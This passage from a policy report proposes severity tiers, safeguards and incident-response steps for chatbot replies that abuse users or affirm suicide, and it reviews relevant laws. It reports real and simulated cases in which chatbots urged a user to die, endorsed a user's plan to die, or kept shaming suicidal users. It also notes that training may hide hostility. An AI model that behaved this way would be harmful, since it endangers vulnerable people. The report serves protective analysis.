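The most useful figure would be the number of abusive replies per billion, because it accounts for most of the difference between the low and high cases. Finding abusive replies is difficult but possible. At ChatGPT's scale, a filter that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in a million would flag 18,000 a week, along with any of the 100 abusive ones it caught. Human reviewers could read that many, but not the 18 million it would flag if it were wrong about one harmless reply in a thousand.

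The company could then check whether users had shown suicidal intent in those conversations. If abuse were random, about 0.15 of the 100 messages would have gone to users who had. If abuse were concentrated a hundredfold among those users, about 15 would have. The company could distinguish the two cases with a single week's data, provided the filter caught abuse equally well in both kinds of conversation.

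Published figures are rarely enough to calculate this risk. OpenAI reported a 65% reduction in responses about suicide and self-harm that fell short of its standards, but gave no absolute rate for real conversations. A 65% reduction would leave a serious problem if one in ten of these responses had fallen short before, but almost none if it had been one in ten million.

The relative risk will remain the hardest input to measure, because too few vulnerable users receive these messages for anyone to compare suicide attempt rates. Companies could at least track what recipients do in the following days, such as whether they return and whether they mention suicidal thoughts, and compare that with what similar users do after a harmless malfunction.

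## How should severity tiers be drawn?

A severity tier is a class of incident that determines how quickly and how strongly a company must respond. A large chatbot service may have to sort thousands of complaints and automatic alerts a week, so it needs a rule for deciding which users to help first. Ranking messages by how offensive they are is a poor rule because it puts a gentle reply that approves of a user's plan to die far below an obscenity sent to someone who wanted a greeting card.

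Liao and colleagues recorded an extreme example of the second error. A simulated widow told Replika that she was about to carry out her plan, and Replika wished her a peaceful night. Without her message, the reply would look like an ordinary goodnight, but a useful set of tiers has to put it in the most severe tier.

### What existing scales grade

Microsoft's content filters sort text about self-harm into four levels: safe, low, medium and high. Bullying that incites self-harm is medium, and the documentation's example for that level is very close to what Gemini wrote to Vidhay Reddy. Text that endorses suicide or explains how to do it is high. This order is sensible and doesn't depend on how offensive the text is, but Microsoft's customers choose the level at which the filter acts. A company that blocked only the high level would let a message like Gemini's through.

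Because the scale doesn't account for who is reading or writing, it can also classify a request for help as harmful. Microsoft's example of low-level harmful text is a plea for advice from a bereaved person who is having thoughts of self-harm. A company that used the strictest setting could block such requests.

The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale grades a person instead. Clinicians use it to rate suicidal ideation on five levels: a wish to be dead, active thoughts of suicide, thoughts that include a method, some intent to act, and intent with a plan. They record suicidal behaviour separately. The higher levels matter most for predicting later attempts. Among adolescents, a history of ideation with intent predicted a risk of a later attempt about four times as high as current ideation did, according to *The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2011).

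Clinicians can ask follow-up questions, but a company may have only one sentence to go on. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) used test messages written to match the Columbia levels but could not separate the top two, because a single statement of intent doesn't rule out a plan.

It is easy to confuse grading how harmful a text is with grading how much danger its author is in. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) points out that researchers call both tasks "suicide content detection". *SuiChat-CN* (2026), a scale for Chinese group chats, combines the two. It is adapted from the Columbia scale, but its last class covers verbal aggression and inducing others to die by suicide, which endanger the reader and are not signs of risk in the author.

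Hospitals use a third approach and grade what happened to the patient. The index of medication errors from NCC MERP (2022), an American council on medication safety, has nine categories. A is a situation that could cause an error, B is an error that never reached the patient, and C is one that reached the patient but caused no harm. D is one that also reached the patient but required monitoring to confirm there was no harm, or treatment to prevent it. E to H cover increasingly serious harm, and I is an error that may have contributed to a death. The index counts emotional and psychological harm as well as physical harm.

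Separating the error from the harm is useful because the same mistake can be fatal for one patient and harmless for another. But a company can't use an index based on outcomes to decide what to do in the first hour after an abusive message, when nobody knows the outcome. Category D comes closest to being usable then, because it counts the need to check on someone as serious in itself.

The OECD's definitions cover potential harm as well. Its *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system leads to harm, and an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to harm. Either is "serious" if the actual or potential harm is a death or serious damage to someone's health. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, add that harm to health includes psychological harm, that near misses count as hazards, and that several small incidents can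 together amount to a serious one.

Gemini's message fits two of these definitions. It was arguably an incident, because Reddy slept badly for days, and also a serious hazard, because it could plausibly have contributed to a death if someone else had received it. The weakness is that "plausibly" has no threshold. Almost any insult could plausibly contribute to some reader's death, so a strict reading would make almost every rude reply a serious hazard.

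Scales built for AI incidents in general tend to overlook psychological harm. MIT's AI Incident Tracker rates severity from 0 to 5 on ten kinds of harm, none of them psychological, according to *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026). Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested reporting criteria on ten cases in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. Psychological harm from chatbots scored 3 out of 5 in several categories but never reached 4, the level that counted as severe. The criteria captured it only when the team treated many conversations as one incident. Gomez and colleagues also recommend adjusting severity for the vulnerability of the people affected.

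### Why the user's situation has to count

The best evidence for that adjustment comes from simulations. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play 30 kinds of user in conversations with nine chatbots. Each user combined one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive–compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) with one of six aims, such as getting permission for something risky or having their distress glorified. The team ran each combination three times with each chatbot, for 810 conversations in total. A second model scored the chatbots' behaviour from 1 to 10 on 13 measures of mental-health risk.

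Chatbot behaviour was most concerning towards users with psychosis or mania and least concerning towards those with obsessive–compulsive disorder. The user's aim also mattered, particularly when combined with their vulnerability. When depressed users wanted their distress glorified, for example, the replies did more to enable self-harm. Simulated healthy users with the same six aims received less concerning replies.

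Concern scores also rose as conversations went on. Weilnhammer's team replaced the first seriously concerning reply in each of about 500 conversations with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Concern scores were lower for at least the next five turns, but only by about 0.4 points out of 10. The team concludes that companies should judge the safety of whole conversations, not isolated outputs.

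That conclusion goes further than the experiment can support. The simulated users were trying to provoke a failure over as many as ten turns, so gradual escalation was the most likely finding. None of them was a student who received abuse in the middle of a homework question. The results are a good reason to consider context and repetition, but not to stop grading single messages.

"Clinically validated" is also generous. The team asked 27 doctors to rate 375 exchanges. The automated scores had a correlation of 0.49 with an individual doctor's ratings, slightly higher than the 0.41 between two doctors. The automated judge was therefore about as reliable as a doctor, but the doctors were not very consistent with each other. None of the ten who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist. The automated scores agreed more closely with those of a psychiatrist on the team, who scored a third of the conversations.

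*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, tested how much the danger of a reply depends on the reader. A language model rated the safety of chatbots' advice on health and money from 1 to 7. The same advice scored about 5 when the model had no information about the user and about 3 when it was told that the user was highly vulnerable.

### A scheme based on three questions

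None of these scales is enough on its own to rate an abusive chatbot message, so the scheme below combines parts of several. It is this report's own proposal, and nobody has tested it. The tiers depend on what the message does, what the user had disclosed, and whether the message was isolated or repeated.

There are four tiers. A company would record and count Tier 1 messages, have a person review Tier 2 messages within a few days and Tier 3 messages on the same day, and act on Tier 4 messages immediately. The table gives the tier for an isolated message.

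| What the message does | Nothing disclosed | Suicidal thoughts disclosed | Intent, a plan, a method or a recent attempt disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults or demeans the user | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Agrees that death is a solution, or affirms a plan | Does not arise | 3 | 4 |
| Urges the user to die | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Gives means of suicide | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Some further rules are needed to apply it:

- If a message does several of these things, the highest tier applies.
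- Telling users that others would be better off without them counts as urging them to die, even if the chatbot never asks them to.
- The tier rises by one, up to Tier 4, if the user has received more than one such message or if the same fault has affected other users.
- Insults that the user asked for have no tier as long as the user has disclosed nothing. The exemption covers only insults.
- Disclosures from the past month count, even if the user made them in another conversation, provided the company still has them.

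The one-month period comes from Nock and colleagues' study of emergency psychiatric patients, whose risk was by far the highest in the first month. Thoughts that include a method go in the last column because one chat message is too little evidence to rule out intent.

Disclosure affects the tier so much because it greatly changes the expected harm. If a message raised everyone's risk by the same proportion, SAMHSA's survey figures imply that its expected harm would be up to 54 times as high for an American adult who had made a suicide plan in the past year as for the average adult. Age matters much less by this measure, since American teenagers attempt suicide a little over three times as often as adults. Companies may still have other reasons to respond faster when the user is a child.

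The right tier for agreement is more debatable. Agreeing with a user's suicidal thoughts may be as dangerous as urging them to die, but it is much more common and harder to distinguish from clumsy sympathy. The companion chatbots in Liao and colleagues' test endorsed harmful beliefs about twice per conversation, on average, when the simulated user had suicidal thoughts but no plan. If all of those replies were in Tier 4, the company could not respond to them immediately. However, the repetition rule moves a second such reply to the same user up to Tier 4, so a company whose chatbot often does this would still be overwhelmed and should fix the chatbot rather than relax the rule.

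Raising the tier by one is also a crude adjustment when a faulty update makes a chatbot insult thousands of people, because the number of new insults per hour then matters more than the severity of any one of them.

### When the outcome is unknown

A company will rarely know what happened to the user after an abusive message, so it should use the tier in the table, which is based on potential harm, and record the outcome as "unknown" rather than "no harm". If the user later turns out to be fine, the company can close the case but should not change the tier. Otherwise, a dangerous fault would look minor in its records because the users happened to be lucky.

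If the company learns that the user attempted suicide or died soon after the message, it should move the case to Tier 4, regardless of its tier in the table. The message may have had nothing to do with the attempt or death, but the company can't find out without investigating, and a user who survived may need help either way.

### Five cases

The next table applies the scheme to five cases and compares each rating with the level the message would probably get under Microsoft's written definitions, which apply to the text alone.

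| Case | Probable Microsoft level | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| A message tells a student doing homework to die | Medium | 3 |
| The same message reaches a user who has disclosed suicidal intent | Medium | 4 |
| A chatbot makes a sarcastic remark about a user's essay | Safe or low | 1 |
| A warm reply affirms a user's plan to die | High if it mentions suicide, perhaps safe if it does not | 4 |
| A character insults a user who asked for an abusive character | Low or medium | None |

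Gemini's message to Reddy, the student, belongs in Tier 3 because it included a request that he die, even though the message was isolated and he had disclosed nothing. A company would not need to wait for a complaint or evidence of distress before investigating. If he had disclosed suicidal intent, the same message would call for an immediate response.

A sarcastic remark about a user's essay is unpleasant but not urgent. The same remark belongs in Tier 3 if the user has just described a suicide plan, even though it may contain no word that a filter would catch. It could confirm the user's fear that nobody takes them seriously, as dismissive remarks did for some patients who described visits to emergency departments.

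The two systems differ most on the warm reply. A filter that checked only the reply could pass Replika's goodnight to the simulated widow, but the scheme puts it in Tier 4 because she had just said she was about to act.

Severity is hardest to judge when the user has asked for an abusive character. Someone who chooses a character called Bully presumably wants some mockery, and a company that recorded every joke as an incident would learn nothing from its records. But choosing Bully when well is not consent to abuse during a crisis. Once the user discloses suicidal thoughts, the first insult belongs in Tier 2 and any further ones in Tier 3. A reply that urges the user to die belongs in Tier 3 even if the user has disclosed nothing.

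This will sometimes grade fiction too severely. Al Nowatzki was testing where a story would go when his Nomi companion encouraged him to end his life, and he was apparently in no danger. A reviewer who reads the whole conversation should be able to lower the tier for a reason like that, but not merely because the user seems unharmed.

### If the company cannot know the user's state

An obvious objection is that a company often doesn't know who is vulnerable, and users don't necessarily tell it. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts about the user to each request for advice, choosing either the facts people said they would be most likely to mention or those professionals considered most relevant to safety. Neither choice fully closed the gap between the ratings made with and without knowledge of the user. The study covered advice about health and money and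 relied on an automated judge, but people in a suicidal crisis have even more reason to withhold information.

The scheme avoids part of this problem by sorting users by what they disclosed, which a company can check, rather than by how they felt. But most of the people in danger will fall in the first column, because by the earlier estimate, about eleven in twelve people who will attempt suicide in the next day have told the chatbot nothing explicit. The lack of a disclosure is therefore no evidence that a user is safe, so a message urging death starts in Tier 3 even when the user has only mentioned homework.

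Placing ordinary insults in Tier 1 carries some risk. A few of the people who receive one will be in a crisis that nobody can see, and the company will only count the message. The only way to avoid this would be to treat every rude reply as an emergency, which would delay help for users who had disclosed a crisis.

Companies may also misjudge what users have disclosed. Krishnan and colleagues tested automated tools on 516 posts from an online forum about suicide, which a psychiatrist had sorted into four levels of risk. The better version of OpenAI's moderation tool chose the right level for 49% of the posts. It tended to overstate the risk, giving the highest rating to 69 of the 123 posts that the psychiatrist had put at the second-highest level. The best general-purpose model, using instructions written by the psychiatrist, chose the right level for 59% of the posts and came within one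 level for 89%. That comparison favours the model, because the same psychiatrist had defined the levels and labelled the posts.

The scheme can tolerate small errors of this kind, because moving one column in the table never changes the tier by more than one. A larger error, such as missing a plan, could put a Tier 3 insult in Tier 1, so a person should check any disclosure that a tool flags as ambiguous.

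### Should every message urging death be in the top tier?

There is a good case for putting all such messages in Tier 4. No consumer chatbot has a legitimate reason to tell a user to die, so the rule would be simple and wouldn't depend on guesses about the reader. Public health has a precedent in the World Health Organization's rule, cited by Gomez and colleagues, that countries must report even a single case of smallpox.

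Gomez's team suggests that a company should act before anyone has confirmed harm if three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its outcome. The message to the student meets the first and third conditions, but severe harm is very unlikely. For a reader who has disclosed suicidal intent, severe harm is still unlikely but much more likely than for the student, and the company knows that this reader may need help now.

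The usual argument against a crowded top tier is alarm fatigue, in which reviewers who see too many false alarms stop taking them seriously. The real cases alone would be manageable, because even a very large service could respond immediately to 100 messages a week. But abusive replies are so rare that even a very accurate filter would flag many more harmless replies than abusive ones, and someone would have to read them all to find the real cases.

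A reasonable compromise is to put unconfirmed alerts in Tier 3 if the user has disclosed nothing, and to let a company with few confirmed cases move all of those cases to Tier 4. The company should still first contact users who have disclosed suicidal intent. Finding and fixing the fault is just as urgent when the message went to the student as when it went to the user in crisis, because the company can't know who will receive the next one.

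## What should safeguards and incident response do?

The best safeguard is a lightweight check on every reply, with stronger action only after a person has confirmed what happened. A company can justify regenerating thousands of harmless replies to stop one abusive message, but not sending police on thousands of needless visits. Companies usually say more about preventing harmful replies than about looking after people who have received one. Reporting laws in California, New York and the European Union would rarely, if ever, require them to report an isolated abusive message.

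### Training and output checks

Training is the first safeguard because it changes what a model is likely to write. In one common method, people compare a model's replies, and the developer trains the model to produce more like the ones they prefer. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that it had trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond supportively. It later reported a 65% fall in substandard replies about suicide, which suggests that further training helps, although the company evaluated its own models.

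*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) cites researchers who argue that this kind of training may hide problem behaviour without eliminating it. A model with a hidden tendency towards hostility could give millions of acceptable replies and then abuse someone who asked a homework question. A model without that tendency could do the same through an unlucky random choice of words, and testers would struggle to tell the two apart.

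Hostile replies that training fails to prevent still have to pass the output check, in which a second program, called a classifier, scores how harmful each reply seems. OpenAI's August post described classifiers that automatically block replies that break the model's safety training, and Microsoft sells similar filters to its customers. The check has to happen before the text appears on the screen, because deleting a message the user has already read does little to prevent distress. Most chatbots display text as they generate it, so the company must either hold back the whole reply until it has been checked or check it a sentence at a time.

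The classifier also needs to check the user's recent messages, or it will approve a gentle goodnight message to someone who has just announced a suicide plan. Replacing a bad reply helped slightly in Weilnhammer's simulations, but it should help more directly when a single abusive message is the problem, because the user would never see that message.

### Stricter checks after a disclosure

Once a user has disclosed suicidal thoughts, a company can lower the score at which its classifier acts. In October 2025, OpenAI said it was taking a related step by moving sensitive conversations to safer models.

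Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of replies go to users with a recent disclosure, and that the stricter setting for these users wrongly flags one harmless reply in 100 instead of one in 1,000. Total false alarms would rise by only 9%. But a distressed user who received 50 harmless replies would have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 5% under the ordinary setting. The stricter setting would add little burden for the company, but it could be hard on the user if every flag led to a refusal.

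Stricter settings also don't help users who don't disclose that they are at risk, and these users are probably the majority of those close to a suicide attempt. The ordinary setting must therefore be able to stop a message like Gemini's by itself.

### Abusive personas

Character.AI's Bully persona kept shaming simulated users who had suicidal thoughts, when it should have stopped. Sarcastic characters can be harmless fun for users who aren't in crisis, so a company could keep them but make them drop the role once a user discloses suicidal thoughts. It could also forbid every character from urging a real user to die. These rules would sometimes interrupt a novelist or someone playing a game, but that seems acceptable.

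Some evidence suggests that developers can keep a model closer to its usual persona. *The Assistant Axis* found that limiting how far a model's internal activity could drift from that persona made harmful replies less common. However, it tested resistance to manipulation and did not measure cruelty towards distressed users. Limits on hostile personas would also do little to stop warm ones from agreeing with a user's hopelessness.

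### Protections for minors

Most protections for minors address long use and sexual content. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companion chatbot operators that know a user is a minor to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to give a reminder at least every three hours to take a break. Operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. These measures would not stop an abusive message, which takes seconds to read.

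In September 2025, OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT that can alert a parent if the company detects signs of acute distress. That November, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats. A ban prevents abuse on that service if the company can tell who is under 18, but teenagers may lie about their age or move to a less careful competitor. An alert could bring help quickly, but a mistaken one might expose a teenager's private conversation to a parent they have good reason to fear. There is no good evidence yet on whether either measure reduces self-harm.

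### Routes to human help

The last safeguard is an easy way to reach a person. OpenAI said in its August post that ChatGPT pointed suicidal users to crisis lines. In December 2025, Anthropic described a classifier that shows Claude's users a banner with crisis resources when a conversation suggests they may need them.

Such routes can be hard to use even in apps made for mental health. Knysh and Pohrebniak (2026), in *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework*, scored six AI apps, including Replika, on how easily a user in crisis could find and use help. Scores ranged from 13.0 to 40.3 out of 65, and no app reached the "Good" category. Apps often buried crisis resources behind the chat, and several sent users to outside websites with broken or inaccessible links. People in acute crisis can have trouble concentrating and making decisions, so each extra tap makes them more likely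 to give up.

The scores describe design and do not show whether anyone was safer. The two authors were among the three raters, and one of them works for Elomia Health, a company in the same field. There is better evidence for crisis support. Knysh and Pohrebniak cite a study of 1,640 emergency patients, some of whom made a written safety plan with staff and received follow-up calls. Over six months, those patients were about 45% less likely to engage in suicidal behaviour than patients who received usual care. However, the researchers did not assign patients at random, and a link to a hotline offers much less than a plan and several calls.

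### Ten thousand false alarms

Every automatic safeguard faces the same difficulty, which is that abusive messages are extremely rare. Suppose one reply in 10 million is abusive, and the classifier catches all of these but also wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000. Among 10 million replies, it will flag one abusive message and about 10,000 harmless ones. In general,

false alarms per true alarm ≈ false-alarm rate ÷ (rate of abusive replies × share caught).

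If the classifier caught only 80% of abusive messages, it would raise 12,500 false alarms for each true one. At the lower rate in the earlier worked example (one abusive reply in 180 million), it would raise about 180,000 false alarms for each true one, even if it caught every abusive message.

A flag is therefore very weak evidence that a reply is abusive. Whether to act on one depends on how much harm the action does when the flag is wrong.

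| Automatic action on every flag | Cost of 10,000 false alarms |
|---|---|
| Generate a new reply | Under three hours of waiting in total, at one second each, and some blander replies |
| Refuse to answer | 10,000 people go without an answer, including some who were asking for help |
| Show a hotline notice | 10,000 people see a notice they may not need |
| Ask an employee to check | 83 hours of work, at 30 seconds each, and 10,000 private conversations read by a stranger |
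| Suspend the account | 10,000 people lose access to the service |
| Call the police | 10,000 needless visits |

Silently rewriting the reply is the only action in the table with small enough drawbacks to use on every flag. The software can have the model write another draft, check that one too, and use a plain fallback reply if both drafts fail. An oversensitive filter may still soften honest criticism or spoil a dark story that the user asked for. The company should also store rejected drafts, because otherwise an effective filter would remove the evidence that the model had become more hostile.

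A second, more careful classifier could then reduce the number of flags that employees read. If it rejected 99% of the false alarms and kept the true flags, 100 false alarms would remain for each abusive message, which would take about 50 minutes to read. A service that sends 18 billion replies a week would still need 1,500 hours of human review a week, or roughly 38 full-time employees. The two classifiers may also make the same mistakes, in which case the second would reject fewer than 99% of the false alarms.

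Calling the police is also a bad response because an abusive output is a fault in the chatbot and does not show that the user is in danger. Even a correct flag would send officers to someone who may only have asked about homework. A company should consider calling emergency services only if the user has separately shown signs of immediate danger, and even then a mistaken visit could be frightening. OpenAI said in its August 2025 post that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

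Shutting down the whole service over one message would cut off everyone who relies on it, including people in distress. A shutdown would make more sense after a faulty release that sent abusive messages to thousands of people, but even then the company could usually stop the abuse by going back to the previous version of the model.

### Needless refusals and hotline notices

Companies may use hotline notices too freely because the notices look harmless. Knysh and Pohrebniak warn that crisis messages triggered by mistake could burden users who are not in crisis or lead people to ignore them. Someone who has seen the same notice many times may not read it when they need it. Others may already have called the line and found it unhelpful.

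Refusals could do more damage. A person who has worked up the courage to describe suicidal thoughts may take a refusal as proof that nobody can bear to hear about them, as some patients did when staff gave them brisk reassurance. But nobody has measured how often needless refusals or notices lead to harm, so we can't say how many would outweigh the harm from one abusive message.

California and New York both require companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and neither state's law penalises a needless referral, which encourages companies to show too many crisis notices. A company can make needless notices less harmful by showing them alongside a proper reply rather than in place of one. If a message is ambiguous, the chatbot can ask directly whether the user is thinking about suicide. Research suggests that asking is safe when someone handles the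 answer well.

### What to do after an abusive message

If an abusive message gets through, the company has to look after the user who received it and stop the fault from reaching anyone else. The table lists suggested times for the four tiers, counted from when the company confirms the message. These times are untested, and a small company might not manage all of them.

| Step | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
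|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the log and withdraw the message | At once | Same day | Within three days | Save the log only |
| Apologise, check on the user and offer help | In the chat at once, and from a trained person within two hours | Same day | Within three days | If the user complains |
| Reproduce the fault and search for other cases | Same day | Same day | Within two weeks | In a monthly review |
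| Fix the fault and retest | Temporary block within a day | Temporary block within a day | Next planned update | Next planned update |
| Disclose | Within 15 days | Within 15 days | In regular totals | In regular totals |

The company should save the conversation before withdrawing the message, because deletion could destroy evidence. The log should include the hidden instructions, any stored memories, the exact model version, the settings and the classifier's scores. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes a similar rule that bars providers of high-risk AI systems from altering a system in ways that could affect the investigation before they inform the authorities. Few consumer chatbots fall under that rule, but any company can keep a copy of the faulty version while it protects users with a new one.

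The company should remove the abusive message so that the user does not have to scroll past it to continue the conversation. But it should not remove the message without explanation, because a user who remembers an insult and can't find it may start to doubt their own memory. It can leave a short note explaining that it removed an abusive reply and how to request a copy. Stopping people from sharing the conversation, as Google tried to do in 2024, limits the spread of a cruel message, but outsiders may need the link to check whether the user provoked it.

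**Apologising and checking on the user.** The company's apology should make clear that the message was a fault, that it was false and that the user did nothing to deserve it. The company should not repeat the insult or call it "non-sensical", which might sound dismissive to someone the message frightened. For Tiers 3 and 4, it should also ask whether the user is having thoughts of suicide and offer an easy way to reach a person. The apology should visibly come from the company, because the user has just learned not to trust the chatbot.

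The company should confirm a flagged message before apologising, partly because apologising after every automatic flag would send thousands of people an alarming apology for something they had never seen. A response can also come too late, since high suicidal intent often passes within hours. For Tier 4, the company should therefore prepare the first message in advance and have reviewers available at night.

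To reproduce the fault, engineers should generate thousands of new replies from the same point in the conversation, because a single rerun will rarely produce the same words. If one in 200 is hostile, something in the conversation is triggering the fault, and others who write something similar are at risk. If none of 100,000 is hostile, the original reply was probably very unlikely, and the output check is the more promising place for a fix. Engineers can also calculate the probability of the exact reply by multiplying the probabilities the model gave to each of its tokens, but this understates the chance of a hostile reply, since the model could have insulted the user in many other ways.

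Engineers should search for other cases by looking for similar wording, similar topics and the same version of the model. They can set the classifier to flag much more than usual, because this search covers far fewer conversations than the live service. The search intrudes on privacy, so the company should let software do most of the reading and limit how many people can open a conversation.

A temporary block on replies like the abusive one can be ready within hours. Retraining the model takes longer and can cause new problems, such as refusals to discuss sadness, so retesting should cover both hostility and needless refusals. If the conversation had produced abuse once in 200 attempts, about 600 attempts without abuse after the fix would give 95% confidence that the rate had fallen below that level. Showing that the fault had gone would take many more.

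When a company makes a public statement about an incident, it should say how many users were affected, what it knows about the cause and what it has changed. It should not identify users or guess at their mental health. If a death may be involved, the company should also follow safe-messaging rules.

### Does reaching out within a day help?

The closest evidence on checking on users comes from Spring Health, a mental health service that employers offer to their staff. *Crisis Outreach, Treatment Engagement, and Outcomes after Suicide Risk Screenings* (Graupensperger, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2025) studied 6,131 people whose questionnaire answers had shown suicidal ideation. Clinicians tried to phone all of them. The service promised a call within two hours to people with a plan, intent or recent suicidal behaviour, and within 24 hours to the rest.

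The clinicians reached 49% of participants within a day. Over the next six months, an estimated 17.0% of the people they reached had suicidal ideation again, compared with 22.6% of those they didn't (odds ratio 0.70, 95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.80). If the calls caused the whole difference, reaching 18 people would prevent one recurrence.

The study was not randomised, so the calls may not have caused any of it. Clinicians tried to contact everyone, and the study compared people who answered with those who did not. Those who answered may have been more hopeful, better organised or keener on treatment. Graupensperger and colleagues adjusted for some differences, including how much participants expected treatment to help, but could not adjust for everything. They also had no data on suicide attempts or deaths, and all of them worked for Spring Health. The paper also gives inconsistent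 figures for the share of participants who attended an appointment, 93.3% in one place and 87.5% in the notes to a table.

A chatbot company would probably achieve less than Spring Health, whose callers were clinicians who could arrange treatment. The people they called had signed up for mental health care and consented to emergency procedures. Many chatbot users have given only an email address and might find a call from the company alarming. The randomised trials of brief caring contacts also found smaller and less certain benefits. Still, a message sent promptly, which the user can ignore, is little burden, and nothing in the study suggests that contact makes people worse.

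The two-hour promise is a useful model for Tier 4, but the steps that followed it are not. If Spring Health could not reach someone at immediate risk, it tried their emergency contact and could then ask emergency services to visit. These people had reported a plan, intent or suicidal behaviour in a clinical questionnaire, which is much stronger evidence of danger than receiving an abusive reply from a chatbot.

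### What companies usually do

Popchanovska and colleagues collected 9,705 entries from three databases of AI incidents, with one news article per entry. They used a language model to extract the responses described in each article and sort them into 32 types. The model found a response in about 6,900 entries. The rest did not describe an AI incident or mentioned no explicit response.

| Reported response | Share of classified entries, depending on the database |
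|---|---|
| Investigating the incident | 30–43% |
| Action by courts, police or regulators | 34–45% |
| Restricting the system or its use | 20–25% |
| Training or support for staff, users or victims | 11–17% |
| Denying responsibility or avoiding a response | 3–4% |

Investigations are fairly common, but support for the person affected seems rare. The fourth row combines help for victims with staff training, extra hiring and public education, so companies must have helped victims in fewer cases than the figures suggest. For example, the row includes Character.AI, which said it had hired new safety staff after a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. New staff may protect future users, but hiring them isn't the same as helping those already harmed.

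Popchanovska's team examined reports of harm to vulnerable chatbot users. After Adam Raine's death, OpenAI announced that it was working on easier access to emergency services, connections to trusted contacts and stronger protections for teenagers. It had separately changed how ChatGPT answered questions about personal problems and added reminders to take breaks. The team classed the longer-term changes as announced only, because it could not tell from the articles whether OpenAI had made them.

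News coverage distorts all of these figures. Journalists are more likely to hear about a lawsuit than a private apology, and a company that stays silent may never appear in an article, so the share for denial and avoidance is probably too low. The categories also require judgment: two people who classified the same 300 entries chose identical sets of labels for only 27% of them, although the language model's labels agreed with each person's more often than the two people's labels agreed with each other. The study shows what companies reportedly did, but it cannot show which responses worked.

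### Do reporting laws cover an isolated abusive message?

Laws on companion chatbots address suicide risk but do not require companies to report individual incidents. California's SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. That could include some general-purpose chatbots, but not those used only for tasks such as customer service. Operators must maintain a protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content, and from July 2027 they must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

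The report must give the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describe the company's protocols. It cannot include anything else, so a company could not use it to report abusive messages. The number of referrals is also a poor measure of safety, because it could rise when more users are in distress, when detection improves or when the chatbot shows more unnecessary notices.

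SB 243 lets people injured by a violation sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A message that urged a user to die might be evidence that the company's legally required protocol was inadequate. But the law doesn't require the protocol to work every time, so one such message would probably not prove a violation.

The New York State Legislature's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) is narrower. It covers systems that remember users, ask unprompted questions about their emotions and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. Operators must detect expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm, refer users who express them to crisis services, and regularly remind users that they are not talking to a human. The law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, and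 the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. It does not require operators to report incidents.

State laws on the most powerful AI models do require incident reports, but for much larger disasters. *California SB 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. One kind of critical incident is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, through specified events such as a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. The other kinds are death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, death or injury after a loss of control, and certain cases in which a model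 deceives its developer.

An isolated abusive message would not qualify by itself. If a death followed, a lawyer might argue that the company had lost control of the model, and the law does not define loss of control. That argument seems weak when the chatbot wrote one cruel paragraph and then behaved normally.

New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions, so it would exclude the same messages. Its ordinary reporting deadline is shorter, at 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that a critical incident has occurred. Large developers that fail to report can face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The reporting duty starts on 1 January 2027, according to New York State Legislature's *Reporting* (2026).

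The EU's AI Act comes closest to covering these messages, because a single death can count as a serious incident. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems must generally report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 10 days if someone has died. But most consumer chatbots are not high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

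A separate duty already applies to the largest general-purpose models, the kind behind the best-known chatbots. Their providers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models sets reporting deadlines of 10 days after a death and 15 days after serious harm to someone's health.

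A company would therefore have to report an abusive message under this duty only if it had led, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm. The Commission's draft guidance, though written for high-risk systems, shows how regulators may interpret the same definition. Under it, serious harm includes a psychological illness that impairs day-to-day functioning, so the few bad days that Vidhay Reddy described would probably not count. A fault counts as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. That is very hard to establish for one message, particularly if the company never checked what happened to the user.
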